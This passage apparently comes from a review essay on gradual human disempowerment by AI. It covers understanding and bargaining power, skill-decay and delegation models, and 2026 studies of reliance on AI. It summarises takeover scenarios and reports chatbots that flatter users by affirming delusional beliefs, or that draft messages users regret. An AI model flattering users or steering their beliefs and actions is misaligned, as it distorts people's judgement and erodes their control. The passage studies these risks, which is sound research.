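The four cases suggest that understanding and bargaining power can't replace each other, so protecting only one would not be enough. People had control only where they had both. Even the coffee buyer has some understanding of what she is buying, because she can taste the coffee. The scientists who warned about the ozone layer had no direct power over manufacturers, but they persuaded governments that did. Four cases chosen to illustrate four combinations can't establish a general rule, but it is hard to think of a case in which people with no bargaining power, even through allies, got what they wanted by understanding their situation.

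Even if control needs both understanding and bargaining power, people can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. In the example of the agencies, voters end the year with the same average, 5.5, whether they can identify only five of the ten harmful agencies and replace those, or can identify all ten but replace only five. Similarly, forty crane operators who know which port handles a part every factory needs may have more influence than thousands of strikers who don't know where a stoppage would hurt.

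Control is therefore like the product of understanding and leverage. More of one can compensate for less of the other, but people who completely lack either have no control. An increase in one also adds more control for people who have plenty of the other. If a government requires AI systems to explain themselves while citizens' leverage shrinks every year, each explanation will give citizens less and less control.

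Leverage has one advantage over understanding, because implicit alignment means people can benefit from being needed even if they understand very little. Understanding has no comparable effect on how a government treats people. Leverage may be the better one to protect if the only goal is for people to live well, but letting them also decide how they live requires protecting both.

### How losing one can cost people the other

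Pyramid replacement takes away understanding as well as leverage. Drago and Laine point out that companies give new graduates simple, thankless tasks that teach them how the company works, so that they can manage others later. When a company stops hiring graduates, their bargaining power weakens immediately, but the loss of understanding could take a generation to become obvious. A company that stopped in 2027 might still have managers in 2050 who had learned the business from the bottom, though there would be fewer of them every year and no juniors for them to teach.

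People don't always lose understanding when they lose leverage, though. Some oil states educate nearly everyone, even though they depend little on taxing their citizens' work. Someone who loses her job to software can study politics or join a campaign, and may come to know more about the economy than she did at work. But she can't easily replace knowledge that people get only by doing the job.

People can also lose leverage because they don't understand what is happening. In the production web, people fail to use their leverage while the firms still need outside suppliers. The town council in the waterworks example may have signed away its power because nobody on its staff could judge the contract. But warehouse workers who can't follow the scheduling software keep their bargaining power as long as the warehouse can't run without them. So losing leverage probably leads people to lose understanding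 more reliably than the reverse, although nobody in this debate has measured either effect.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička's August 2026 critique is the most detailed objection to gradual scenarios. He argues that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI and treat people as onlookers. He expects conflict, perhaps between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. Many who lose their jobs will be highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were. Psychologists have also found that people who feel their freedom is threatened often try to get it back.

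One possible result is what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", in which people's expectations of advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives. Predicting disempowerment could then prevent it. This is a good answer to the problem of people acting too late in the production web, because people who are afraid in advance still have leverage.

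People don't need an accurate understanding of AI to fear it. Jedlička writes that whether AI caused a company's layoffs matters less than what the public blames for them. Not needing an accurate understanding makes it easier to start a movement, but not to get a good result. For example, people who blame AI for layoffs caused by a bad merger may win a ban that protects no jobs.

The 2023 Writers Guild of America strike, which Jedlička mentions, had a better result. Film and television writers could see how studios might use AI against them, and the studios needed their scripts. After 148 days, the writers won limits on the use of AI, including a rule that studios can't require them to use it. The same strike would be much weaker if studios could get scripts they liked from software.

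Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with AI-run security forces could prevent unrest. Jedlička objects that they hardly explore the possibility of conflict, but he doesn't show that the security forces would fail. He accepts that suppressing an upheaval can strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. He also warns that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky, and that people could still lose control for good. His critique makes a smooth decline less plausible, but people could also lose control after decades of strikes and riots.

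His point about differences between countries is a stronger challenge to the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent. He expects AI to develop differently in the European Union, because of its labour protections, and in China, because of the Communist Party's control of the economy, than in the United States. If one large region kept its people economically necessary, others could copy it. But that region would have to withstand competition from places that had automated everything, and the strict countries in Critch's story could not.

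### Whether people would notice and vote

Many people expect voters to notice that they are losing influence and elect someone who will stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these voters would have to compete with companies that gain influence over government and public opinion as they replace workers.

*Memetic Capture* gives another reply, for culture only. It accepts that people can in principle recognise when they lose economic or political power. But culture shapes what people want, so if AI gradually changes a culture, people may experience this as their own tastes changing and feel no loss. They would then have no reason to organise a boycott or vote against it.

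This may be true, but it is hard to test, because novels and television also changed what people wanted, and nobody could compare themselves with the person they would otherwise have been. It is also a large concession to the optimists, because if the economy changes before the culture does, people will have a warning they can recognise.

That warning may be less noticeable than optimists expect. A mass layoff angers many people who share an employer, but in Drago and Laine's hiring freeze, graduates are rejected separately and may each conclude that they interviewed badly. Published statistics on graduate hiring would help them see the pattern without explaining how AI works.

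Voters also have less influence to begin with than the objection assumes. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on most of the questions, so the majority often got what it wanted anyway. The majority can rely on this only while the two groups agree, and their interests may well differ on replacing workers with AI.

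### Whether owners would keep control

Another objection is that people could stop working and still control the economy because they own it. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes this as a world where humanity lives on the profits of AI while contributing little or nothing. He considers it possible, and perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view, but he doesn't expect ownership to be enough to keep people in control.

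His answer, which Kulveit and colleagues also discuss, compares human owners to landed aristocrats, who lost power as the economy changed despite their property. This can happen even if no one confiscates their land. Suppose aristocrats own land worth half of a country's wealth. If land gains 1 per cent a year in value and all other wealth grows by 4 per cent a year, their share falls to about 19 per cent after fifty years, even though they are richer than before.

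An aristocrat could have avoided this by selling land and buying shares in railways, and people today can buy shares in AI companies. But they have to choose the right companies and notice if managers are cheating them. Property gives its owners bargaining power, but they need some understanding to use it. Christiano's investors own plenty of property but have no idea how it is being used, and their advisers convince them that their money is changing the world.

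Owners also need courts and police to enforce their claims, and these institutions may depend on AI too. Even if ownership protected owners, it would do little for people who own almost nothing. The poorer half of American households own about 2 or 3 per cent of the country's household wealth.

### Control at the scale of humanity

Chin and colleagues also apply their definition of control, the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, to humanity as a whole. At that scale, control is the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. Humanity has no central authority, no explicit objectives, and no designed process for monitoring its situation and responding. Its goals emerge from what billions of people and many institutions argue about, buy, copy and reject.

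A society can lose control while every company and government in it is achieving its own goals. Chin and colleagues describe this loss as the accumulation of local decisions to delegate, which are often rational for whoever makes them. A shipping company that automates its scheduling may have more control over its ships than before. If every industry does the same, people may lose the ability to choose a different kind of economy, even though no company has lost control of anything it was responsible for.

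The definition also requires that people be able to set goals, which the table of understanding and leverage leaves out. 80,000 Hours mentions a possible future in which people flourish in a society that benevolent AI systems run for them, and notes that some people might not consider this a catastrophe. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the people in that society would not be in control if they couldn't change the systems' goals. The definition can't settle the moral question of whether that matters if they are happy.

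Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but acknowledge that this leaves open how influence is distributed among people. A world in which a thousand owners direct everything might get the same score as one in which eight billion people each have a small say. Drago and Laine are worried about the first world, where humanity is still in control in a sense, but most people are not.

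Chin and colleagues also worry that human institutions are becoming too alike. In the past, different institutions made different mistakes, so some could succeed where others failed. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the market for direct business access to language models. If hospitals, courts and banks rely on similar models, they may make the same mistakes and leave people with no independent institution to notice an error or take over the work.

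Chin and colleagues suggest obligations that increase with an AI company's importance to society, just as financial regulators require larger capital reserves from banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. The bank rules include a top category that regulators keep empty to discourage any bank from growing large enough to enter it. An equivalent rule for AI companies would preserve some alternatives without requiring regulators to understand each model. Regulators would have to introduce it while they could still do without those companies' services.

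## 2026: models of reliance and understanding that feed on each other

Regulators can do without an AI company's services only if somebody else can still do the work. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 describe how that ability could disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. People who hand some of their work to AI get less practice, so they understand the work less well and become worse at checking what the AI produces. Doing the work themselves then looks slower and riskier, so they hand over more of it.

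Reliance and declining skill can reinforce each other in a single person. An accountant who lets software reconcile the books gets worse at spotting errors in them, so she has less reason to look for them. She can probably recover the skill by practising, as long as she can still get accounts to practise on.

The loop can also run through spending on training. When people expect machines to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to teach it, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". Suppose a qualification costs $120,000 and raises pay by $15,000 a year. A student who expects software to take the job after seven years would earn back only $105,000, so she studies something else. If enough students do the same, employers run short of qualified people and have to buy the software, even if it is worse than everyone expected. A forecast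 can therefore start the loop before the software can do the job well. But a shortage also raises pay, which may draw students back unless the software arrives before they finish their training.

Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, described how human comprehension could decline without anyone forgetting anything. People who put an AI system to work today often have to understand it quite well, but he pointed out that AI could also automate the work of understanding a field and applying AI to it. People then train AI on its results, as in his 2021 story, so nobody has to understand the systems, and people may learn even less from the next deployment.

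Christiano didn't think this was bad in itself. He doesn't know how an Amazon warehouse works either, but he trusts that somebody runs it towards goals he likes. In his scenario, however, hardly any human knows what is going on in the most important fields. He agreed with an audience member that people would be more likely to understand AI if there were fewer systems and more human work went into each deployment.

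### When a loop has a tipping point

A loop of this kind doesn't always lead to collapse, since it may only make a small loss somewhat larger. An invented example shows what a collapse requires. Let *u* be a country's understanding of the systems it depends on, from 0 to 1, and let *h* be the share of decisions that people still work through themselves, so that reliance is 1 − *h*. Suppose that

*h* = *u*² / (*u*² + (1 − *u*)²)

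next year's *u* = 0.8*u* + 0.2*h*

Four fifths of next year's understanding carries over from this year, and the rest depends on practice. None of these numbers comes from data.

| Understanding at the start | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.560 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.440 | 0.25 |

The boundary is at 0.5, and people work through enough decisions to keep learning only when *u* is above it. The tipping point exists because *h* changes faster than *u* around the boundary. People work through 60 per cent of decisions when *u* is 0.55, but only 40 per cent when it is 0.45. If *h* were equal to *u*, understanding would stay wherever it started.

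A temporary shock can therefore have a lasting effect. Suppose the country's understanding is at 0.60 when a budget crisis closes its training colleges for a year. Understanding recovers without help if it drops to 0.55, but if it drops to 0.45, it keeps falling after the colleges reopen, although nothing else has changed.

Outside effort can still reverse the fall. Ten years later, with understanding at 0.25, a government starts a training programme that adds 0.1 a year to whatever change the formula gives. Understanding passes 0.5 in the fourth year, and the programme can then stop. If the government gave up after three years, at 0.47, understanding would fall again. A single year would have been enough if it had acted at 0.45. In this example the formula never lowers understanding by more than about 0.03 a year, so any effort that adds more than that succeeds if it lasts long enough. Crossing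 the tipping point becomes permanent only if nobody can make that effort, perhaps because nobody is left who can teach, or because those who want the programme lack the power to get it funded.

### Skill and delegation in one person

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, found a similar boundary in a more detailed model of one person who does many comparable tasks. The person has skill *s*, from 0 to 1, and delegates a share *p* of the tasks to an AI with fixed skill *a*. Performance falls short of perfection by (1 − *s*)² on tasks the person does and by (1 − *a*)² on tasks the AI does. Skill and delegation change as follows:

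rate of change of *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − *Dps*]

rate of change of *p* = *Kp*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the equation for skill, (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) is what the person learns from the tasks she still does. She learns more from them when she has more left to learn. *Dps* is what she forgets by delegating, and *D* sets how fast she forgets. In the equation for delegation, she delegates more while the AI performs better than she does and less while it performs worse. *K* sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors *s*(1 − *s*) and *p*(1 − *p*) keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

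If she always delegates the same share *p* of her tasks, her skill settles at (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + *Dp*), whatever its starting level. If she never delegates, it approaches 1. With *D* = 2, the paper's default, it settles at one third if she always delegates half of her tasks.

If she adjusts the share of tasks she delegates based on her results, there are two stable outcomes. Either she is fully skilled and delegates nothing, or she has no skill left and delegates everything. Suppose she and the AI both start with a skill of 0.5. If she delegates less than a third of the tasks, she learns more than she forgets and overtakes the AI. She then gets better results by doing the work herself, so she delegates even less. If she delegates more than a third, she falls behind the AI and gets better results by delegating, so she delegates even more.

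Better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the same person has to keep her delegation to one ninth or less to end up fully skilled. Beginners are most vulnerable because they can end up without skills after delegating only a modest share.

People in this model lose their skills even though they judge the AI accurately. A teacher or other outside judge scores every task correctly, so people delegate more only when the AI does better. The model doesn't include the inability to check AI output, which would presumably make the loss of skill worse. In a variant where people overestimate the AI, they lose skill from a wider range of starting points.

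Huang and Vishnoi also prove that someone who starts out less skilled than the AI will, from some point on, perform worse than she would have without it, even if the AI helps her for a long time first. If she ends up fully skilled, the difference shrinks to nothing. This result depends on the assumptions that unaided practice leads to perfection and that the AI stays imperfect. If an AI does a task better than any human expert, people who delegate the task may lose their skill and still get the best results. A society might reasonably accept that loss of skill in protein folding but not in auditing its government.

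The two outcomes also appear in several variants, mostly in simulations. In one variant, people learn something by studying the AI's answers, so they keep some skill in the bad outcome, but there is still a boundary between the two outcomes.

### Debt that goes unnoticed in quiet years

The people in Huang and Vishnoi's model respond to their latest results and never look ahead. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, a draft marked as preliminary, argues that people who do look ahead would still let their abilities decline. Each person has a stock of cognitive capital, *k*, which is the ability to reason and check without AI. She also has a stock of cognitive debt, *b*, which consists of reasoning she produced with AI and couldn't reproduce, verify or correct alone. Each period she chooses the share *a* of demanding steps to hand to AI, and an amount *x* of deliberate practice. The next period's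 stocks are

*k*′ = (1 − δ)*k* + ℓ(1 − *a*) + ν*x*

*b*′ = (1 + *r*)*b* + *d*(*a*) − ρ*x*

Capital fades at the rate δ, and unaided work, ℓ(1 − *a*), and practice rebuild it. New reliance adds *d*(*a*) to the debt, and practice reduces it. The debt also grows at the rate *r*, because a gap in someone's understanding makes further gaps more likely. In Meng's simulation *r* is 0.10, so without practice, existing debt doubles in a little over seven periods.

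In normal times a person's output is *k* × *G*(*a*), where *G* is a multiplier that grows with AI use. When the AI fails or a problem is beyond its abilities, the multiplier shrinks and the person also loses output in proportion to her debt. Until then she may have no sign of the debt.

The multiplier works against the loop, because someone with less ability gains less from AI. Meng's first proposition implies that, other things being equal, people who lose ability will use AI less. For the loop to continue, something else must increase reliance, and the model includes two candidates.

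One is a false sense of safety. People judge the risk of failure by how often they have seen failures, so their estimate falls with every quiet period. If it falls by a tenth each time, it drops from 30 per cent to about 10 per cent after ten periods. They then rely on AI more, their debt grows relative to their capital, and the true risk rises. Meng calls this a "cognitive Minsky moment", after the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that calm in financial markets encourages dangerous borrowing.

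The other is a fixed target. A worker with a capital of 50 who has to produce 100 units needs AI to double her output. If her capital falls to 40, she needs AI to multiply her output by 2.5, so she has to use it more, even though each use now gains her less. After a failure, people in this position use more AI to repair the AI's mistakes.

Meng's proof that debt keeps growing relative to capital during quiet times leaves out deliberate practice, although people in the model choose to do some. With enough practice, the ratio might not rise. The false sense of safety also depends on people learning only from failures they have seen, and Meng accepts that someone who also reasoned about the hidden debt wouldn't necessarily feel safer. For example, professionals who took a yearly exam without AI would see their scores fall long before a crisis.

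A more convincing argument is that people rely on AI more than is good for society even if each judges her own interests correctly. Everyone benefits when other people can catch an AI's errors, but those who maintain that ability receive only part of the benefit. Workers who use AI heavily also raise the output that employers expect from everyone else. Meng therefore proposes a tax on AI use that rises with society's ratio of debt to capital.

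### Knowledge that nobody replenishes

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), an economics working paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes a related loop in the knowledge a community shares. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about her patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. An AI that tells her how to treat the patient removes her main reason to make that effort, and the profession loses her contribution.

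Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the dynamics to one equation. If *G* is the stock of general knowledge and *e* is average effort, next year's stock is (1 − δ)*G* + λ*e*. Suppose that 5 per cent of the stock becomes outdated each year and people's efforts exactly replace it. If they halve their effort, the stock eventually halves too, though about three quarters of it remains after fourteen years. The model also assumes that effort is less rewarding when there is less general knowledge to build on, so people reduce their effort again, which creates the loop.

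In the full model, if people cut their effort sharply enough as AI improves, general knowledge can either end up plentiful or collapse to zero in the long run. More accurate AI makes collapse possible from a wider range of starting points, and above some level of accuracy it happens from every starting point. People keep getting good advice about their own cases throughout, so each has reason to be satisfied with the AI. If AI can produce some general knowledge without human effort, general knowledge still falls, but not to zero.

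Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate how sharply people cut their effort, and Kallel and El Louadi consider this the most important unknown. People might spend the time they save on harder problems and add more to shared knowledge than before. The evidence so far is ambiguous. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, programmers posted about a quarter fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a public help site, relative to comparable sites. They may be contributing less, or they may now be reasoning about the same problems in private chats and company wikis.

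Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model don't overlap, so there are no older people to preserve knowledge while younger ones learn. Adding them would probably slow a collapse, but they can only pass on knowledge if they have someone to teach. In the growth model of *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), novices pick up an expert's unwritten knowledge by doing routine tasks beside her. If machines take over those tasks, she may retire without passing it on, as in the companies Drago and Laine describe, which stop hiring graduates.

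Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that society might be better off if AI gave less accurate personal advice. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, the best policy is a temporary moratorium on AI agents, to lift general knowledge back above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. In the model, a government can therefore reverse a collapse that is under way. But a government seems unlikely to keep such a cap for long, since patients would have to accept worse treatment today for the sake of medical knowledge decades from now.

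In the model, more effective pooling of what people learn has no such drawback and always helps. But it may matter who does the pooling. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that an AI that gathers people's beliefs and feeds them back can't reliably improve learning if it updates too quickly, and that several AI systems trained on local or specialised data do better than a single global one.

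### The claim that government can't recover

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* applies the loop to government and claims that it ends in irreversible disempowerment. Its central equation is

*C*′ = *C* × (1 − δ*D* − α)

where *C* is an institution's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations, and *D* is the share of decisions about resources that it delegates without deliberation. The term α applies only when the capacity goes unused. As *C* falls, *D* rises. In the paper's middle scenario δ is 0.08 and α is 0.09, so a ministry that delegates everything and stops deliberating loses 17 per cent of its capacity each year and has about 16 per cent left after ten years.

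Nothing in this equation can increase *C*, however many people the ministry hires or trains, so the model assumes the decline it is supposed to explain. A quantity that keeps shrinking by a fixed percentage will eventually fall below any threshold above zero, including the paper's point of no return. The paper reports that this takes from 8 to 50 years across its slow, middling and fast assumptions. If training restored just 5 per cent of the missing capacity each year, the same ministry would settle at about 23 per cent. The paper also reports that its most ambitious reforms would let capacity recover, but this equation can't produce a recovery.

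The case for irreversibility therefore rests on a separate argument, that rebuilding human expertise would cost too much to compete with AI. This may be true, but the equation can't support it because it doesn't include costs or budgets.

The paper's historical evidence is weak as well. It reports that American federal spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and that its share of all federal spending fell from 86 to 52 per cent. The 2007 figures imply a total budget of about $174 billion, but the actual budget was well over $2 trillion. Even correct figures would provide little evidence about AI, because governments could not delegate much to it for most of that period.

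### What would break the loop

Going by the models, rules about practice would work better if they applied regardless of people's level of understanding. In the invented example, if the law required people to work through 60 per cent of decisions, a country that had dropped to 0.45 would recover to about 0.58 after ten years, and no shock could tip it into decline. Aviation has a mild version of such a rule. Since 2013 the American regulator has encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, to keep up the skill. *Policy myopia* similarly proposes reserving some important government decisions for human deliberation and protecting the budgets of institutions that plan for the long term.

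Penalizing delegation also helps. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a penalty of 0.21 on each delegated task makes an AI with a skill of 0.8 only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.5. Someone with a skill of 0.5 could once again delegate up to a third of her tasks without losing her skills. A school could impose such a penalty on its students fairly easily. A company with competitors abroad would find it harder, for the same reason that the boards in Critch's production web stopped meeting.

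These models describe how people could lose their understanding, but none of them includes leverage, meaning how much the economy and the state still need people. They would have to include it to describe disempowerment.

Nobody has fitted any of these models to a society. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to fit theirs to individuals, using records of which tasks people delegated and how well they did on occasional tasks without AI. If the model is right, people who start on opposite sides of the estimated boundary should diverge. A ministry could collect similar records by having its staff decide a random sample of cases without AI every year. It would have to start while the staff could still decide cases well, to have a baseline for later results.

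## 2026: measurements of understanding among AI users and in organisations

In 2026, researchers measured parts of the loop between reliance on AI and understanding, mostly by testing programmers, students and other volunteers over short periods. Nobody seems to have published records from a ministry that had its staff decide some cases without AI, which would show how much they still understood.

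### Errors in one's own code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write two short Java programs, one on their own and one with a chatbot. Participants also read the description of a third program but didn't write it. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a finished version of the third, and asked participants to find them without help. They had kept this test secret so that nobody would study the code more closely than usual.

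| Program | Errors found | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Both of a participant's programs had passed the same kind of tests before the researchers planted the errors, so the test results did not show that she understood one less well than the other. Each program contained four planted errors, so people missed about one extra error for every three programs they wrote with the chatbot. They finished programming in about 15 minutes with the chatbot instead of 25. The extra half minute they spent searching for errors is small compared with the time they saved, though a missed error could be expensive in a program that handles payments.

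Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had found 59 per cent of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34 per cent of those in the chatbot's code. People also forget code they wrote, so the advantage might be smaller if somebody has to repair the program six months later.

Understanding was worst among participants who pasted the task description into the chatbot and kept most of the code it produced. But participants chose how to work, and those who find programming difficult may be more likely to work this way. About a third of participants rated their understanding of the chatbot's code lower than their understanding of their own, but screen recordings showed no obvious sign that they checked the chatbot's code more thoroughly to compensate. Participants who rated their understanding higher tended to find errors faster.

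The tasks were tiny, and the chatbot used a fairly small model that failed one of them on the first attempt in all ten of the researchers' trials, so participants had to engage with its code. People who use coding agents, which can build a whole application, may have less reason to do so. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent did substantially worse than chatbot users on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for.

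### Confidence in wrong answers

People are worse at noticing what they don't know when an AI gives them a plausible answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, 359 people attempted seven short problems, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

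The researchers gave 238 of the participants a chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some randomly chosen problems and the obvious but wrong answer to others. Participants consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. Those with one solved 71.0 per cent of the problems on which it was instructed to give the right answer and 31.5 per cent of those on which it was instructed to give the wrong one.

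The drop of 14 percentage points in accuracy is a better measure of the harm than the share of wrong answers people followed. That share, four out of five, overstates the harm because these were mistakes people tend to make anyway. Without a chatbot, they got more than half of the problems wrong.

The chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, although about half of its answers were wrong. Some of this increase was justified, because people with the chatbot solved about 51 per cent of the problems overall, 5 points more than people without it. But their confidence rose by nearly 12 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from about 20 points to 26.

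Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments, for a total of 1,372 participants. The pattern persisted under time pressure and when participants received payment and feedback for each answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar problem, even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

These experiments measure reliance and self-knowledge. They don't show that anyone lost an ability, since a participant who copied a wrong answer could presumably still have solved the next puzzle alone as well as before. But misplaced confidence matters for gradual disempowerment, because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it or ask someone who knows better.

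### Skills after the AI is gone

Researchers can only find out whether people learn less with AI by testing them without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares trials that randomly assigned access to AI. Shen and Tamkin found that AI users learned less, and Liu and colleagues found that people did worse on their own after having AI help. Fan and colleagues found no detectable difference in knowledge, while Contractor and Reyes found a benefit.

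The last column of the table below converts each result into the share of people without AI help who would outscore the average person with it. The conversion assumes that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread.

| Trial | Participants | Effect on unaided performance, in standard deviations | Unaided learners who beat the average AI user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | −0.74 | 77% |
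| Liu and colleagues | 1,222, in several trials | −0.42 | 66% |
| Fan and colleagues | 117 | None detected | About half |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | +0.27 | 39% |

Shen and Tamkin studied developers who were learning an unfamiliar software library. On average, those with AI understood it less well afterwards, scoring 17 per cent lower on a quiz, and they didn't finish significantly faster.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which appears to describe Contractor and Reyes's trial, reports that one study session without AI raised students' scores by about one standard deviation, and that AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. Part of the benefit remained a week later. However, students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores.

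*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the price of AI help with logic puzzles. Participants' rewards per puzzle phase rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 when help was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. This order fits the idea that easy delegation reduces practice, but the evidence is weak. If AI made no difference, a gap this large between cheap help and no help would still occur by chance nearly one time in ten.

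The trials agree more about how people should use AI. In Liu and colleagues' trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In Contractor and Reyes's, the benefit was concentrated among those who asked for explanations. Shen and Tamkin's lowest scorers had delegated the work to AI. But, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out about Shen and Tamkin, only access to AI was randomised, and participants chose how to use it. People who ask for explanations might learn more anyway. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of the participants a chatbot that offers only hints.

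### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

People also ask chatbots about their partners, health and faith, and these questions may have no correct answer to score. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their co-author Raymond Douglas had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

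The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't truly her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In its example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could reduce her comprehension by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It could also disempower her without any loss of comprehension, by pressuring her into ranking the economy above nature or by drafting a public comment for her that misstates her position.

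By this definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Someone with a GPS receiver who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered by that loss. This usefully qualifies the trials of skill formation, because whether a loss matters depends on what the skill is for.

A conversation rarely reveals what somebody truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They found severe potential to distort a person's beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In most of these, the chatbot agreed too readily with something the user already believed, such as that colleagues and the police were conspiring against him. They found signs in 0.048 per cent of conversations that people had adopted a distorted belief and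 acted on it. In another 0.018 per cent, people had acted against their values at the chatbot's suggestion, for example by sending a message it had written and regretting it at once.

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. AI models rated the conversations. More than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

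These rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people are affected. If severe distortion occurred at random, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have a 53 per cent chance of at least one severe case. If it mostly affects a few people who return to the same delusion every day, nearly everyone else will have none. The data also can't show what people would have believed without a chatbot.

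In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users rated the conversations with this potential more favourably than average. That fits the finding that training for approval can make a model's errors more convincing, though some people may simply like being told what to do.

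Sharma and colleagues suggest that such small effects might matter for society because people will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with AI working alone. If those teams are more efficient but express their members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing it. Nothing in the conversations shows that this is happening.

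### Teams that can't explain their software

A team can understand a program that none of its members understands completely, so testing individuals isn't enough. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software, whereas in Meng's model the debt belongs to one person. She distinguishes it from technical debt, which is code that is hard to change, and from intent debt, which builds up when nobody writes down what the software is for and why it works as it does.

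Storey's main example is a team of students on an entrepreneurship course who were building a product quickly. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when she questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. The institutions Weizenbaum described lost this understanding over years, as programs were patched and programmers left.

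Storey describes only one team and doesn't compare it with teams that worked without AI. She lists several warning signs, such as developers who are afraid to change the code, newcomers who can't get oriented, and knowledge that only one person has, but each can have other causes.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) collects 76 sources on the subject, most of them articles by software practitioners. One practitioner contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Others describe approving changes they haven't fully read, or getting lost in their own projects.

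Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed online sources rather than surveying practitioners. They deliberately give no frequencies, because people who write about a problem online aren't a representative sample. The sources may also have influenced one another. More of them appeared in March 2026 than in any other month, just after a blog post by Storey popularised the term, although the researchers excluded those that merely repeated her. The review shows what worries some practitioners but doesn't measure how many teams have lost understanding or how much they have lost.

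It also collects ways to measure the problem. Some practitioners track how long a team takes to recover from a failure. One proposes a quarterly review to check whether two engineers can explain each frequently changed file. The review tests understanding more directly than recovery time does, since recovery can be slow for many reasons. Another practitioner warns against recording individual scores, and Tavantzis and colleagues add that engineers who fear a bad evaluation would hide what they don't know.

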